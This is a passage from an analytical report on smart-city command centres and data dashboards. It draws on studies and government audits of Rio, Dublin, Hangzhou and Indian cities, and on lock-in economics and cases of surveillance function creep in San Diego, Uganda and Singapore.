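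The audience also seems to have affected a decision in the storm of April 2014. The city declared a state of alert on the 14th, and broadcasters reported from the centre for the next 48 hours. Luque-Ayala and Marvin say that officials decided against an evacuation because they wanted to protect the centre's credibility with the public. That may have been a good reason, since families who spend a night in a shelter unnecessarily may ignore the next siren. It may also mean that officials put the centre's reputation ahead of a small risk of deaths. Their account isn't enough to tell which it was, but a researcher with only rainfall records and casualty counts would not have known to ask.

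### Who the cameras in Rio left out

Gaffney and Robertson (2018) were much more critical in *Smarter than Smart*. They examined both the operations centre and the security centre that the state government runs for the police, drawing on site visits, interviews with press officers, and preliminary interviews with IBM and Samsung employees who had worked on the installations.

*Rio de Janeiro's Smart City* (2016), from the Indonesian research centre CfDS, repeats several of their criticisms and cites a 2016 version of their work. The security centre concentrated on the city proper and left out the periphery, although, according to CfDS, much of the crime was moving there. Residents had no part in either centre's decisions. This uneven coverage can distort crime figures even if nobody falsifies them. If cameras help police record more crime in the middle of the city, the outskirts will look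 safer by comparison.

The two pairs of researchers also heard different accounts of how the authorities handled protests. According to CfDS, Gaffney and Robertson found that the authorities counted protests, along with floods and landslides, as "natural disasters" to prevent. Police allegedly cut mobile phone service during the demonstrations of 2013 and 2014. Luque-Ayala and Marvin quote the operations centre's director as saying that it took no view on the demonstrators and just kept the rest of the city moving around them. They conclude that the operations centre works mainly by keeping things flowing, and that coercion belongs to the state's control room. Both accounts can be true, since Brazil's constitution gives policing to the state and federal governments. But the two rooms exchange information, so an image of a march that the operations centre uses to manage traffic could also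 reach the police.

### Choosing the indicators in Dublin

*The praxis and politics of building urban dashboards* (Kitchin, Maalsen and McArdle, 2016) follows the Dublin Dashboard from its first planning meeting to its launch on 19 September 2014. Kitchin and McArdle built the dashboard. Maalsen joined as an ethnographer for six months, attended 13 of about 34 meetings and interviewed one of the two builders. Kitchin and McArdle knew why they made each choice, but they also had some reason to judge their own work favourably.

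The project began in November 2013 as university research, with no city official involved. In December the city council told the university that it was preparing to commission something similar, and the two decided to cooperate. The council wanted 37 indicators. After searching government websites and asking around, the builders found that only ten were available at least once a year for Dublin or a smaller area. There was almost no suitable data on education, health or population apart from a census every five years. One of the ten, water consumption, later disappeared when the service was privatised.

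The builders then dropped their plan for a chosen set of indicators and decided to include as much data about the city as they could find, from any source, and to link to good existing tools. This was a sensible response to the shortage, and it gave residents maps of crime, housing and planning. But it also meant that the content depended heavily on what public bodies had happened to collect. Residents could easily mistake the gaps for a deliberate judgement about what matters in Dublin. Kitchin and colleagues accept that any dashboard gives a partial view from a particular vantage point.

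Few departments refused to share data. The council's departments worked separately, so finding the right person could be hard. Most people were willing to help but had no time or money to publish their data automatically. If a department released its figures as a PDF, somebody had to copy them out by hand. Staff held back for other reasons, such as data protection or worry about outside scrutiny, in only a couple of cases.

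Staff may have been so relaxed partly because the dashboard carried no targets. The builders raised the idea at a meeting in March 2014, but the council had no agreed targets, and the researchers did not think it was their place to set political ones. They thought targets could have led to conflict with the council, because the site would have become a way to judge performance instead of a source of background information. By Campbell's reasoning, the lack of targets should also have kept the figures fairly free of distortion, since nobody's career depended on them, but it had the drawback that nobody had to act on them.

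The builders and the council never signed a contract. The site ran on a university server, and the two sides never formally discussed who would maintain it in the long term. The council wasn't tied to a supplier, but a change in research funding could have ended the service. The dashboard received another four years of funding and grew to 56 modules. The study ends at the launch, so it can't show how often planners or residents used the modules.

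### A dashboard project that failed

Many projects never launch. For *'Anyway, the dashboard is dead'*, Sadowski (2021) followed strategic planners in an Australian city for two years as they tried to build two data dashboards. He began when the projects did, without knowing how they would end. He describes stubborn institutions, bureaucratic momentum and unexpected troubles, followed by frustration and failure.

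Sadowski argues that stories of failed projects often go untold. A dashboard that never opens has no web page to review, no users to survey and no launch publicity. Collections of case studies therefore probably make these projects look more successful than they are. The Dublin and Australian studies cannot show how often projects fail, or which of the many differences between the two cities mattered.

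### How Alibaba and Hangzhou built City Brain together

Caprotti and Liu spent two months in Hangzhou over two visits in 2018. They interviewed 11 technology executives, five city officials and two taxi drivers, took guided tours and attended trade fairs. Their findings differed from the account critics of smart cities often give, in which a technology company imposes a finished product on a passive city.

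Seven employees of the city's transport department helped design City Brain. They asked for particular figures and indices, and Alibaba built them. One official recalled a superior's instruction that the software should serve the department's demands, "rather than letting the software tell us how to design it". In 2017 the city also created a data bureau to standardise how departments handled digital records. Staff who helped specify a system are better able to question its supplier, which may offer some protection against lock-in. Even so, Caprotti and Liu stress that the companies had far more technical knowledge than the city.

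Hangzhou also wanted City Brain to succeed as a product. Interviewees said the project supported the local digital economy, in which the city had invested, and one transport official said more than 70 mayors had visited. By the end of 2018, 15 other Chinese cities and Kuala Lumpur had adopted the platform. Officials with this interest in its success were unlikely to say much about its faults to visiting researchers.

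Limits on new uses sometimes came from the central government. Hangzhou tried to launch a digital identity card, but an interviewee at the data bureau said Guangzhou got the permit instead. The interviewee thought the state limited what a city could do more often than the technology did.

Hangzhou promotes courtesy on the road, and one of the taxi drivers said that the system can wrongly record a driver as rude if a camera catches someone walking around the taxi at a certain point. The penalty is three licence points and 100 yuan. Caprotti and Liu had only this driver's word for it, so nobody knows how common the mistake is. Alibaba's accuracy figure would not show who is penalised for such errors, and the company's executives had little reason to raise the matter.

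### The data path through the big data bureau

The fullest account of how City Brain gets its information comes from Tsai, Lin and Wang, in *Urban management in authoritarian China*, a chapter that ANU Press published in 2026. They interviewed ten local officials and three scholars from official institutions between June 2020 and May 2022, and they also used government documents and state media. In their description, data passes through five stages:

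1. The city's leaders form a group under the party secretary or the mayor, which oversees a big data bureau.
2. The bureau collects raw records from city departments and from the districts and counties.
3. It puts the records in a shared government database, which feeds City Brain.
4. City Brain analyses the records and returns the results in a form that departments can use.
5. Special teams, with members from several departments and one agency in charge, act on the results.

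The police-led traffic team shows what the last stage adds. Officers used to go to every accident to work out who was at fault. Now cameras on the main roads identify the vehicles, and the system can call out police and an ambulance within 20 seconds, according to a state newspaper that Tsai and colleagues cite.

In Dublin the builders had to rely on goodwill to get data from busy departments, whereas Hangzhou counts how much data each of its 101 departments and localities uploads and uses the figures in officials' annual appraisals. The mayor severely criticises the heads of units that upload too little, and their chances of promotion fall.

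This rule probably does persuade departments to share. It also creates an indicator that is easy to distort, because departments can raise their upload totals with duplicates or old files that nobody needs. Tsai and colleagues report no such cases, and their evidence for the rule is an article in the *People's Daily*, so this distortion is only what the theory of gaming would predict. A commentary on similar platforms, Sixth Tone's *The Pluses and Pitfalls of China's Tech-Enabled Governance Push*, suggests that cities faced bigger difficulties than volume. Departments collect data to different standards, so cities can combine only a small part of it, and some officials fear that a powerful data centre will end up directing their work.

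Staff who enter data do more than record or falsify it. *The State's Politics of "Fake Data"* (Liu and boyd, 2026) draws on ethnographic studies of a street-level agency in China and the US Census Bureau. It reports that officials balanced accuracy against their organisation's needs when they created, corrected, colluded over and added to records. The earlier model of gaming distinguishes only real from false improvement, but an official who corrects a record by guesswork to make it usable fits neither category well. The Census Bureau case is also interesting because Campbell had used the census as his example of figures that people could trust.

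Hangzhou had hoped that private companies would supply much of City Brain's data, but an employee of its command centre told Tsai and colleagues that most of it came from the city's own departments and affiliated bodies such as hydropower companies. Company data was only supplementary, because firms define and calculate things differently and converting their records took time and money. For example, a payment company may know where an account holder shops, but the housing office needs to know who lives in a flat. If the employee is right, a supplier's hold over Hangzhou comes mostly from the software and maintenance that the city outsources, and much less from the data.

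The programmers also needed departments to know what they wanted. The transport department wanted to reduce rush-hour congestion, so the programmers could write a program that measured traffic flow and speed on the main roads. They struggled with the social credit system, China's scheme for scoring trustworthiness, because officials had not yet decided how to calculate the scores or what the punishments would be.

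### Better information and the same promotions

Tsai and colleagues think City Brain greatly improved how the city is run, and traffic is their best example. The police can send officers where they are needed, and taxis and buses get information about which areas are crowded. Tsai and colleagues also repeat a claim that Hangzhou needed 150,000 traffic police on duty every day before 2016. This is hard to believe, because it would be about one officer for every 70 residents in a city of around ten million. Caprotti and Liu mention a force of 200 officers with a direct link to the system in 2018.

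Caprotti and Liu also cite a 2020 report to a US congressional commission, which credited City Brain with moving Hangzhou from China's fifth most congested city to its 57th. The change is consistent with faster traffic, but the ranking also depends on congestion in other cities, and new roads or metro lines would improve Hangzhou's position too.

Tsai and colleagues' chapter mainly argues that better information does not change what officials are promoted for. Keeping social order is a "hard target" in local officials' annual appraisal, so they used City Brain first for disease control and policing, and put less effort into matters such as welfare grants, school attendance and public utilities. One interviewee said officials lost points during the pandemic if they failed to suppress rumours or trace infected people. Tsai and colleagues expect these priorities to last as long as the appraisal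 does. Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict the same, since making every task easier to see on a dashboard does not by itself make every task worth an official's time.

Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than the argument. Tsai and colleagues say that Hangzhou had no team dedicated to people's livelihoods, only one combined team for leftover matters. But their list of teams includes health care, environmental protection and tourism. They also describe a service for more than 350 elderly people who live alone, in which City Brain alerts a social worker if someone's electricity use suddenly drops sharply. Tsai and colleagues suggest that officials may care about this mainly because a neglected death could bring protesters onto the streets. They may be right, but almost any useful public service could count as preventing unrest on that reading. A better test would be to change the appraisal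 rules in some districts, keep the platform the same, and see whether officials used it differently.

Tsai and colleagues use Zhengzhou, in central China, as their example of a smart city that failed. The city had used smart city technology for several years, but when torrential rain hit in July 2021, its monitoring and flood-control systems performed badly, and there were many casualties. Tsai and colleagues blame the division of the bureaucracy between national ministries and local governments, which they say slowed the flow of information between departments.

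That explanation fits their argument, but they did no fieldwork in Zhengzhou and cite a press article for the failure. The rain may have been more than the drains could carry, or a warning may have reached an official who did nothing. The case does show that installing such a system does not guarantee a good response. It also tempers the Hangzhou government's report that shared data had helped in Jiande during the floods a year earlier. A log of which warnings went to whom, and when, would show whether Zhengzhou's systems failed to detect the danger or people failed to act.

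Staff can also have too many alerts to act on. In one unnamed city in eastern China, officials upgraded 620 cameras in a residential district to spot propped-open doors, drying laundry and dogs off the lead, and passed each problem to local workers. According to a Sixth Tone commentary, if a tenth of residents leave a door unlatched, there will be more alerts than staff can handle. With 10,000 residents, that would be 1,000 doors a day, which would take 33 hours to close at two minutes each. Workers would have to ignore most of the alerts or neglect everything else.

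### Limits of the interviews

Tsai and colleagues do not claim that their conclusions apply outside Hangzhou, a fairly rich city. Rio and Hangzhou are also among the world's most famous smart cities, so neither is a good guide to an ordinary control room with a small budget and broken equipment.

Many of Tsai and colleagues' interviewees were reluctant to discuss social control. Some spoke more openly once they trusted the researchers, who could gain that trust because one of them had taught in mainland China for years. Most of the interviews they cite on how City Brain works were with its command centre staff and members of the health-code team, so the account of what other departments neglected comes largely from people outside those departments. Caprotti and Liu's interviews were similarly unbalanced, with 16 executives and officials and two taxi drivers.

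The findings also go out of date quickly. Rio's centre had almost 600 cameras in 2013, according to KUNC's *Rio goes high tech with an eye toward olympics world cup* (2013), and more than 800 a year later. The city has since added security uses to its cameras, so accounts of the mild operations room of 2014 are partly out of date. Hangzhou has added language models to City Brain. Tsai and colleagues' interviews ended in 2022, before China created a National Data Administration, whose effect on cities they could not yet judge. The reasons people gave for their decisions, such as fear of false alarms or of a bad appraisal, may well still apply after the equipment has been replaced.

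Interviewees can contradict each other about simple facts. Officials at Rio's operations centre told Gaffney and Robertson that Samsung had donated hardware and screens in exchange for tax breaks. A Samsung official said there was "no relationship whatsoever" between the company and the city, although Samsung's name was prominent on the video wall. A contract or tax record might have settled the matter, but more interviews probably would not have.

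## Government audits and supplier contracts

Government auditors can settle questions that interviews leave open because they can demand contracts and invoices and inspect the equipment. India's audit record is particularly detailed. Its national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), has examined the Smart Cities Mission in several states, including the command centres. The auditors mostly compare what a city bought with what the rules and the contract required.

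### Dehradun's devices

In July 2019 the Indian city of Dehradun hired Hewlett Packard Enterprise to build a command centre and run it for five years, for ₹294.43 crore (₹2.94 billion, or roughly $35 million). The centre was due in May 2020 but opened in March 2022. *Implementation of Smart Cities Mission in Dehradun* (2026), by India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), covers it mainly in the chapter *Project Management and Execution*. The contract required field devices to work 97% of the time, measured monthly, and on 7 November 2023 the auditors counted how many were working.

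| Device | Installed | Working | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance cameras | 517 | 505 | 98% |
| Traffic lights | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Public address speakers | 24 | 17 | 71% |
| Number-plate cameras | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| Emergency call boxes | 107 | 60 | 56% |
| Environmental sensors | 50 | 27 | 54% |
| Message boards | 50 | 27 | 54% |
| Red-light cameras | 105 | 56 | 53% |
| Speed cameras | 4 | 2 | 50% |
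| Smart traffic sensors | 76 | 21 | 28% |

Only the surveillance cameras reached 97%. Of the other 494 devices, 266 (54%) were working. A one-day count can differ from a monthly average, since a device that was not working that morning might have worked all October. But the city's managers blamed roadworks, which usually disable equipment for much longer than a day. After the centre opened, construction crews rebuilt junctions, and the equipment there had to be removed. Some of the crews were working on another of the same city company's projects under the same national mission. Hewlett Packard Enterprise estimated that reinstalling the equipment would cost ₹1.91 crore.

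The environmental sensors had a different problem. Nobody needed their readings, because the state pollution board already ran four monitoring stations in the city, and the city's message boards showed the pollution board's figures. The sensors could measure only six of the twelve pollutants in the national standard, as the board had pointed out in October 2020, a month before the city installed them. The auditors called the ₹2.62 crore spent on them unfruitful and rejected the government's offer to move them elsewhere. That seems a little harsh, because the six pollutants include both sizes of particle, and 50 sensors could show differences between streets that four stations would miss, though nobody was using them for that.

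The centre also had no disaster-recovery site, a copy of its systems elsewhere that could take over in an emergency. The city had planned to use one at a state agency for free. The agency then asked for ₹0.57 crore a year, which would have added about 4% to the contract's running costs, and the centre opened without a recovery site. The centre, the agency and the state's data centre all share one building in a zone of high earthquake risk, and cloudbursts caused near-flooding in the area in August 2021 and August 2023. A flood could disable the centre just when the city needs it to direct the response.

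Security testing stopped once the centre opened. Testers had examined its 14 applications beforehand because the city needed certificates to open it. The certificates expired in February 2023. Government guidelines call for a test every six months, but by the time of the audit nobody had repeated the tests, and five of the applications had changed version. The city's contract with the testers covered only the first round.

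In the summary of CAG's *Performance Audit of Implementation of Smart Cities Mission in Dehradun*, the auditors also credit the centre with better traffic management and with help in public safety incidents, but give no figures for either. The state government accepted all 12 of their recommendations.

### A centre that reported dead cameras as working

The auditors could hardly have visited 1,011 devices in Dehradun in a day, so they probably took much of the count from the centre's own system. In Faridabad, an industrial city next to Delhi, the command centre's own system was badly wrong.

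Honeywell built Faridabad's centre under a ₹159.40 crore contract that included five years of maintenance. The centre opened in February 2020 with 1,486 cameras at 168 junctions. For CAG's *Implementation of Smart City Mission in Haryana*, auditors checked the cameras at 25 junctions on 26 October 2023. No junction had all its cameras working, and 12 had no working cameras. The centre's report for the same day listed all of these cameras as fully functional.

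The police had noticed the problem a year earlier. They found 233 working cameras, about a third of the 695 that the centre's report had listed a week before, and asked for an explanation. The auditors found no record of a reply. The state government later argued that there was no reason to doubt the reports, because the software generated them automatically. But automatic reports can still be wrong. For example, the software might list a camera as working because the equipment box at the junction still responds to a signal, even if someone has cut the camera's cable. The audit does not establish what went wrong in Faridabad. Honeywell was responsible for maintaining both the cameras and the centre that reported on them, so it had little reason to look for an error that made its maintenance look good.

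This is indicator distortion in the centre's figures about itself, which the auditors exposed by visiting 25 junctions. If cities use reports like Faridabad's for the housing ministry's marking scheme, which rewards working devices, a city with hundreds of broken cameras could get full marks on that item. Dehradun's figures are more believable because its system recorded nearly half of the other devices as broken, so it could at least record failures.

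### Do cameras outlast the other devices?

Only 57% of Dehradun's number-plate, red-light and speed cameras were working, hardly better than its environmental sensors, even though traffic fines bring in money. This makes it harder to conclude from the city's table that cities keep watching people and let useful services decay.

Faridabad contradicts the idea more strongly because the devices that failed there were surveillance cameras. Honeywell had also taken down 614 of them in 2022 because the national highway authority was widening roads, and they were still in storage in June 2024. In Delhi's camera scheme, more than 32,000 of 264,000 cameras were out of order, according to NDTV's *32,000 Faulty Cameras, 15,000 Missing*. About 88% were working, which is better than most of Dehradun's devices but below Dehradun's 97% standard.

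Mangaluru, a city in the southern state of Karnataka, fitted location trackers to its public vehicles. CAG's *Implementation of Smart City Mission* (2026) reports, in the chapter *Implementation of Projects and Monitoring*, that in May 2024, 114 of the 118 trackers on waste trucks were live, as were all 18 on ambulances and fire engines, but only 8 of the 35 on state buses. The auditors also visited five of the city's 20 bus shelters with passenger information screens and found none of the screens working. The contract for the shelters had expired and the city had not renewed it.

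These cases suggest that devices last when somebody depends on them every day and somebody else is paid to repair them, unless roadworks put them out of action. These two conditions seem to matter more than whether a device is used for surveillance. The evidence is thin, since it comes from four cities and the inspectors used different methods in each.

In *Command and control governance in the 100 smart cities mission in India*, Praharaj (2025) analysed investment and implementation across all 100 command centres. Cities favoured mobility, surveillance and utilities over social and environmental uses. A city's size strongly affected how far it adopted its centre and how well the project went. Praharaj also found that the arrangements for running the centres give companies more control over public affairs.

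Some cities built command centres but dropped the services that would have supplied them with data. Chennai spent ₹51 crore on a command centre after dropping its plans for traffic management and streetlight monitoring, according to a report on a state audit in DT Next, a Chennai newspaper. DT Next reports that the audit also found that Tirunelveli, farther south, had a water-monitoring system without the units that collect data on water flow.

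### Software that departments did not want

Hewlett Packard Enterprise's system in Dehradun included a ₹4.55 crore module for tracking waste collection, with tags for household bins, location trackers for trucks, sensors for weighbridges and face recognition for staff. The module went live in March 2022. The company running the smart-city projects wrote to the municipal corporation, which collects the rubbish, in April and again in December, but the corporation had still not used the module by February 2025.

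The audit does not give the corporation's reasons. The state government offered to modify the module if the corporation proposed changes, which suggests that the people who collect the rubbish had little say in its design. In Hangzhou, by contrast, transport staff told Alibaba which figures they wanted. Workers may also dislike a system that records their faces and arrival times, though this is a guess in Dehradun's case.

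Four Karnataka cities built similar systems for a total of ₹15.43 crore. The auditors concluded that none of the four had put them to use, but their own evidence shows partial use in two. In Belagavi, staff scanned between 56% and 73% of the 112,704 household tags in May 2024, and nearly all of Mangaluru's waste trucks were sending their location. Both systems fell short of their targets. Auditors are supposed to find waste, and a total for wasted money makes a stronger finding than a list of partly used systems. Such totals are therefore worth checking against the details, as a supplier's figures would be.

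All seven Karnataka centres opened between ten months and more than three years late. Connecting departments to them sometimes took even longer. In Hubballi-Dharwad, the police had not linked their cameras to the centre despite several letters, and the bus rapid transit company did not say where its cameras were. The state government said that some departments' systems were not ready and that others refused to share data for security reasons.

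The auditors treat the failure to share footage on the common platform as poor coordination, and for flood response it is. It also limits function creep, since other departments cannot reuse footage they do not receive. But the safeguard is weak, because it depends on one department's reluctance to share and does not restrict how the police use their own cameras.

### Who pays after the mission

The national mission ended on 31 March 2025, and so did the central grants that had paid for most of the centres. A centre costs ₹2–3 crore a year to run, according to *Smart cities' command rooms face uncertainty* (Chatterjee, 2025). But Dehradun's contract sets aside ₹66.53 crore for five years of operation, or about ₹13 crore a year. The lower estimate may leave out repairs to devices on the street, which would be a serious omission given how many of them break.

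Project budgets covered five years of operation and maintenance, according to the Centre for Financial Accountability, an Indian group that monitors public finance. Cities therefore start paying these costs at different times. Dehradun's five years end in March 2027, while Faridabad's ended in February 2025 if they began when the centre opened. As more cities take on these costs, auditors may find the equipment in worse condition in 2028 than it was in 2023.

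Only about a third of India's urban command centres had a very good business plan, according to a ministry official's evidence to the parliamentary Standing Committee on Housing and Urban Affairs. CAG's *Financial Management* reports that only 53 of Karnataka's 645 smart-city projects were meant to earn money, and that the income would go to municipal corporations or trusts instead of the companies that ran the projects. The state government replied that it had since raised the number to 130, and that roads and drains cannot reasonably be expected to make a profit.

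Bhopal and Ahmedabad give their command centres a share of traffic fines, and Dehradun has proposed the same. If Dehradun's centre received ₹250 from each fine, it would need more than 500,000 fines a year to cover its annual cost of ₹13 crore. A centre that depends on fines would have much more reason to repair its red-light cameras than its emergency call boxes, and it would lose money if drivers began to obey the rules.

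Hewlett Packard Enterprise recommended other sources of income to Dehradun, including advertising, paid Wi-Fi and the sale of data, but the city had adopted none of them by the time of the audit. Selling records collected to manage traffic would be function creep, unless the city had approved the sale when it set up the system. Centres short of money will probably receive similar recommendations.

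The ministry has also considered having one centre in each state serve several smaller cities. Sharing would cut the cost per city, but it would also put the records of many more people in one place. The ministry was open to a private company running the shared centres.

### What it costs to leave a supplier

Private contractors run most of India's centres, and the ministry expects city bodies to take over when the contracts end. A city that cannot run the system itself must renew with the same supplier or switch to another. The cost of switching largely determines how much the existing supplier can charge.

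Suppose that leaving would cost a city 40 million, made up as follows. The figures are invented, but each kind of cost is real.

| Source of lock-in | What the city would pay for | Cost (million) | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data formats | Converting old records for the new software | 6 | Regular exports in an open format |
| Integration work | Reconnecting cameras, sensors and departments' databases | 14 | Published interfaces, with the city owning the connecting code |
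| Staff training | Retraining operators and running both systems for a while | 5 | A handover period at an agreed price |
| Proprietary analysis | Rebuilding the alert rules and links that staff made in the old software | 7 | The right to a usable copy of them |
| Finance | Early-repayment charges on the supplier's loan | 8 | The right to repay early without a charge |

The supplier offers a new five-year contract. If it charges 5 million a year more than an equally good rival, staying costs an extra 25 million, which is less than the 40 million cost of leaving, so the city should stay. The two choices cost the same at 8 million a year extra, and the city gains by leaving only if the supplier charges more than that. In general, if leaving costs S and the contract lasts T years, the supplier can charge a premium of up to S/T a year before the city would gain by leaving.

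Leaving the supplier costs 40 million now, while the premium for staying is spread over five years. A city that borrows at 5% should give less weight to the later payments, which raises the highest premium worth paying to about 9.2 million a year. The decision-maker's time horizon matters even more. A mayor who cares only about the two years before the next election would accept a premium of up to 20 million a year to avoid the cost of leaving, although the city would pay 100 million over the full five years.

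Part of the cost of changing suppliers is the risk that the move fails. If the move costs 25 million and there is a one in ten chance of a failure that does 150 million of damage, the expected cost is 40 million. A supplier can therefore strengthen its position without changing its software, by persuading officials that a failed move is likely.

Lock-in does not necessarily make a city worse off overall. If two bidders both expect to collect 40 million extra at renewal, each can afford to bid up to 40 million less for the first contract, and that discount can offset the later premium. This works only if there is real competition for the first contract and officials save the discount for the renewal. Cities also have a reason to ask for the renewal price in the first tender, when they can still choose another supplier.

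Suppliers will also charge for the terms in the last column of the table. If the terms cut the cost of leaving from 40 million to 25 million, the highest premium the supplier can safely charge falls from 8 million a year to 5 million. Over five years that saves the city up to 15 million. The terms are worth less than that at signing, because the supplier might not have charged the full premium.

Integration is the largest item in the example because each connection needs a department's consent as well as code. That consent can come slowly, as Hubballi-Dharwad's letters to the police show, and a new supplier might have to ask for it again.

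A loan from the Export-Import Bank of China paid for the "safe city" camera network that Huawei built in Islamabad. A government must repay such a loan whoever maintains the cameras, so the debt is a reason to keep the supplier only if leaving would trigger early repayment, or if the government would need new money for replacement cameras while still paying for the old ones.

### Contracts that allow a change

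Five cities in Karnataka had to replace their centres' core software because its maker withdrew it. In 2019 a state agency hired a contractor to build a shared data centre and software platform for the cities. The contractor used Cisco's Kinetic for Cities, and Cisco later announced it would end the product in December 2024. The shared platform was still not in operation.

The contract required the contractor to promise that the products it offered would not reach the end of their life within five years of the bid, and that their makers would support them for at least five years after the opening. If a maker's support runs out early, the contractor must replace the product at its own expense, and the agency can deduct the cost from the contractor's payments or bank guarantee. In July 2023 the contractor proposed a replacement. The agency set conditions, and in April 2024 it rejected the proposal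 because it did not meet the original specifications. In December 2024 the agency accepted a platform from AVEVA, part of Schneider Electric. It also charged ₹2.18 crore in damages for delay, about 13% of what it had paid.

This is encouraging evidence that contract terms can work, but it was an easy case. The platform was not yet running, so the cities had little data in it and few habits to change, and the main contractor stayed the same. Even so, agreeing on a replacement took 17 months from the first proposal.

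Other cities had penalty clauses but did not fully enforce them. In 2021, Bengaluru gave Fluentgrid a ₹95.99 crore contract to finish its centre in eight months, but the work took more than two years. The city's consultants calculated a penalty of ₹2.92 crore. The board refused to waive it in November 2023, then four months later approved a rate of ₹2,000 a day for a further extension. The state government puts the penalty at ₹0.08 crore, and the auditors found no sign that the city had collected the ₹2.92 crore. In Bhubaneswar, consultants recommended charging Honeywell ₹5.91 crore for delay, but the city did not, according to CAG's *Detailed Compliance Audit on Implementation of projects under the Smart City Mission*.

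Lock-in could explain this leniency, since a city with a half-built centre has good reason not to quarrel with the only company that can finish it. The cities had also caused some of the delay. Bengaluru was late in choosing a location, and Bhubaneswar failed to provide sites and power for equipment that then sat uninstalled for more than three years. The state government also blamed Covid-19. The auditors called Bhubaneswar's decision an undue favour to the contractor, but the files they describe do not show which of these reasons influenced it.

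### New York and Germany

The New York police changed supplier in 2017. They had used software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company, to find links between people, vehicles and cases, and they replaced it with Cobalt, a system they had developed with IBM technology. The department had its own raw records, but press reports that summer described a dispute over the analysis that staff had produced with Palantir's software, which the police wanted in a form that Cobalt could read. Such analysis, the fourth row of the table, is easy to overlook when signing a contract because it does not exist yet. The police could leave Palantir partly because they had already built an alternative, which a small city could rarely afford to do.

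New York City and Microsoft developed the Domain Awareness System, which combines the police's cameras, plate readers and databases, and announced it in 2012. Under their agreement, the city receives 30% of Microsoft's revenue from selling the system to others. If sales go well, this offsets some of what the city pays. It also gives the city a financial interest in praising the system, much as Hangzhou wanted City Brain to succeed as a product.

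In Germany the disputes over Palantir are mostly about privacy, but the contracts also affect the outcome. Police in the state of Hesse have used Palantir's software since 2017. In February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the laws on automated data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg gave the police too much freedom. Hesse rewrote its law and kept the software. Bavaria had signed a framework contract in 2022 that lets other German police forces buy the software without holding their own tender. This saves them months of work, but rivals cannot bid before a force adopts the software, when it could still choose another supplier without switching costs.

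Baden-Württemberg's police signed a five-year contract for the software in 2025, before the state parliament had passed a law allowing them to use it. The state would have owed the money whether or not parliament passed the law, so the contract should not have influenced anyone's vote. But members who voted against the law would have had to explain why the state was paying for software that its police could not use. Parliament passed the law later that year.

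## Case records of monitoring tools put to new purposes

Police in Baden-Württemberg could not use Palantir's software until the state parliament passed a law allowing it. Officials elsewhere have often started using monitoring data for new purposes and sought approval afterwards or not at all. Council papers, ministers' speeches, state audits and disciplinary findings document several such cases in enough detail to judge them by the same test.

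To find out whether function creep happened, and how serious it was, one can ask:

- What purpose did the responsible body approve, and what had officials told it?
- What use followed?
- Who authorised that use?
- Did the law at the time allow it?

What officials said a tool was for matters as much as the wording of its approval, because that wording is often vague. If a council approves cameras for "public safety", almost any police use will fit. A new use can also be lawful and still break a promise officials made. Comparing a tool's use with its approved purpose won't identify systems whose approved purpose is itself the problem, such as Xinjiang's integrated policing platform.

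### San Diego's streetlights

In December 2016 San Diego's council voted unanimously to replace about 8,600 streetlights with LEDs and to fit about 4,200 of them with sensors, including cameras. General Electric would lend the city $30 million, to be repaid over 13 years from lower electricity bills. City officials promoted the sensors as a way to study traffic, pedestrians and the air, according to Voice of San Diego, a local news site.

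In August 2018 San Diego police asked City Hall for footage that might help with a murder in the city centre, and City Hall provided it. By January 2020 they had requested footage in more than 200 investigations. The San Diego City Attorney's Office's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020) breaks down the first 246, which include 44 homicides or attempted homicides and 79 traffic incidents, but also 11 cases of vandalism and one of illegal dumping. The footage was clearly useful, and in one case it cleared a driver whom another motorist had blamed for a crash that killed the driver's wife.

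The city attorney argued that the council had approved police use of the streetlight footage. The ordinance mentioned "traffic control, parking optimization, and public safety", and the price list described software for viewing photos and video. But two councilmen who had voted for the lights told Voice of San Diego that they hadn't known the police were using the footage. One of them, Chris Cate, remembered staff assuring him that the police could not get the raw video. The hearings had lasted only a few minutes. The city attorney was right about the text, but the police use was function creep when judged by what councillors thought they were buying. It broke no city rule because the city had no rules on police access.

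The police wrote their own rules in March 2019, seven months after the first request. Under these rules, cameras would overwrite video after five days, the police would keep a log, and nobody would add facial recognition or licence-plate readers to the lights. In September 2020 the mayor switched the sensors off until the city had an ordinance on surveillance technology, as Cities Today reports. Under the ordinance, which the council passed in 2022, a privacy board reviews each technology and the council votes on it.

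The police then proposed new streetlight cameras with built-in plate readers, which their 2019 rules had banned. The privacy board advised against the proposal, but the council approved it in August 2023. A month earlier, the council had narrowed the ordinance's definition of surveillance technology, according to a press release from the City of San Diego (2023). Under the San Diego Police Department's *Surveillance Use Policy* (2025), the new cameras are used for policing and do not count vehicles, bicycles or pedestrians, although a traffic study had justified the original sensors.

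### Huawei and the opposition in Uganda

Uganda's capital, Kampala, has a $126 million camera network from the Chinese company Huawei, which police say is meant to cut crime. In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan intelligence officers spy on Bobi Wine, a pop star turned opposition politician. According to the article, which Kaieteur News (2019) reprinted, a team at police headquarters spent days in 2018 trying to get into his WhatsApp and Skype messages with spyware, then asked Huawei's staff for help. Police later swarmed a concert where opposition speakers were due to appear and arrested Wine and dozens of supporters. Huawei and the Ugandan government denied the story, according to DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019).

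This allegation is about phones, though people often mention it alongside the Kampala cameras. A 2010 law already gave the government broad powers to intercept messages. If the allegation is true, a supplier's engineers did work unrelated to the cameras. It is not evidence that the police used traffic or crime footage against politicians.

Uganda's police cameras may have been used to track the political opposition. One opposition leader told reporters that they were "just a tool to track us, hunt us and persecute us", according to BusinessLive's *Ugandan police say CCTV system will cut crime, but citizens are sceptical* (2019). Police also planned to connect the cameras to the tax, identity and immigration agencies, according to Privacy International's *Huawei infiltration in Uganda*. But the contract's details are secret, so outsiders cannot tell which uses the government approved or whether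 a later use goes beyond them.

### Singapore's contact-tracing data

TraceTogether, Singapore's Covid-19 app, used Bluetooth to record which other users a person had been close to. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, told parliament that "this data is only used for contact tracing" (Balakrishnan, *TraceTogether Programme*, 2020). By January 2021, 78% of residents were taking part.

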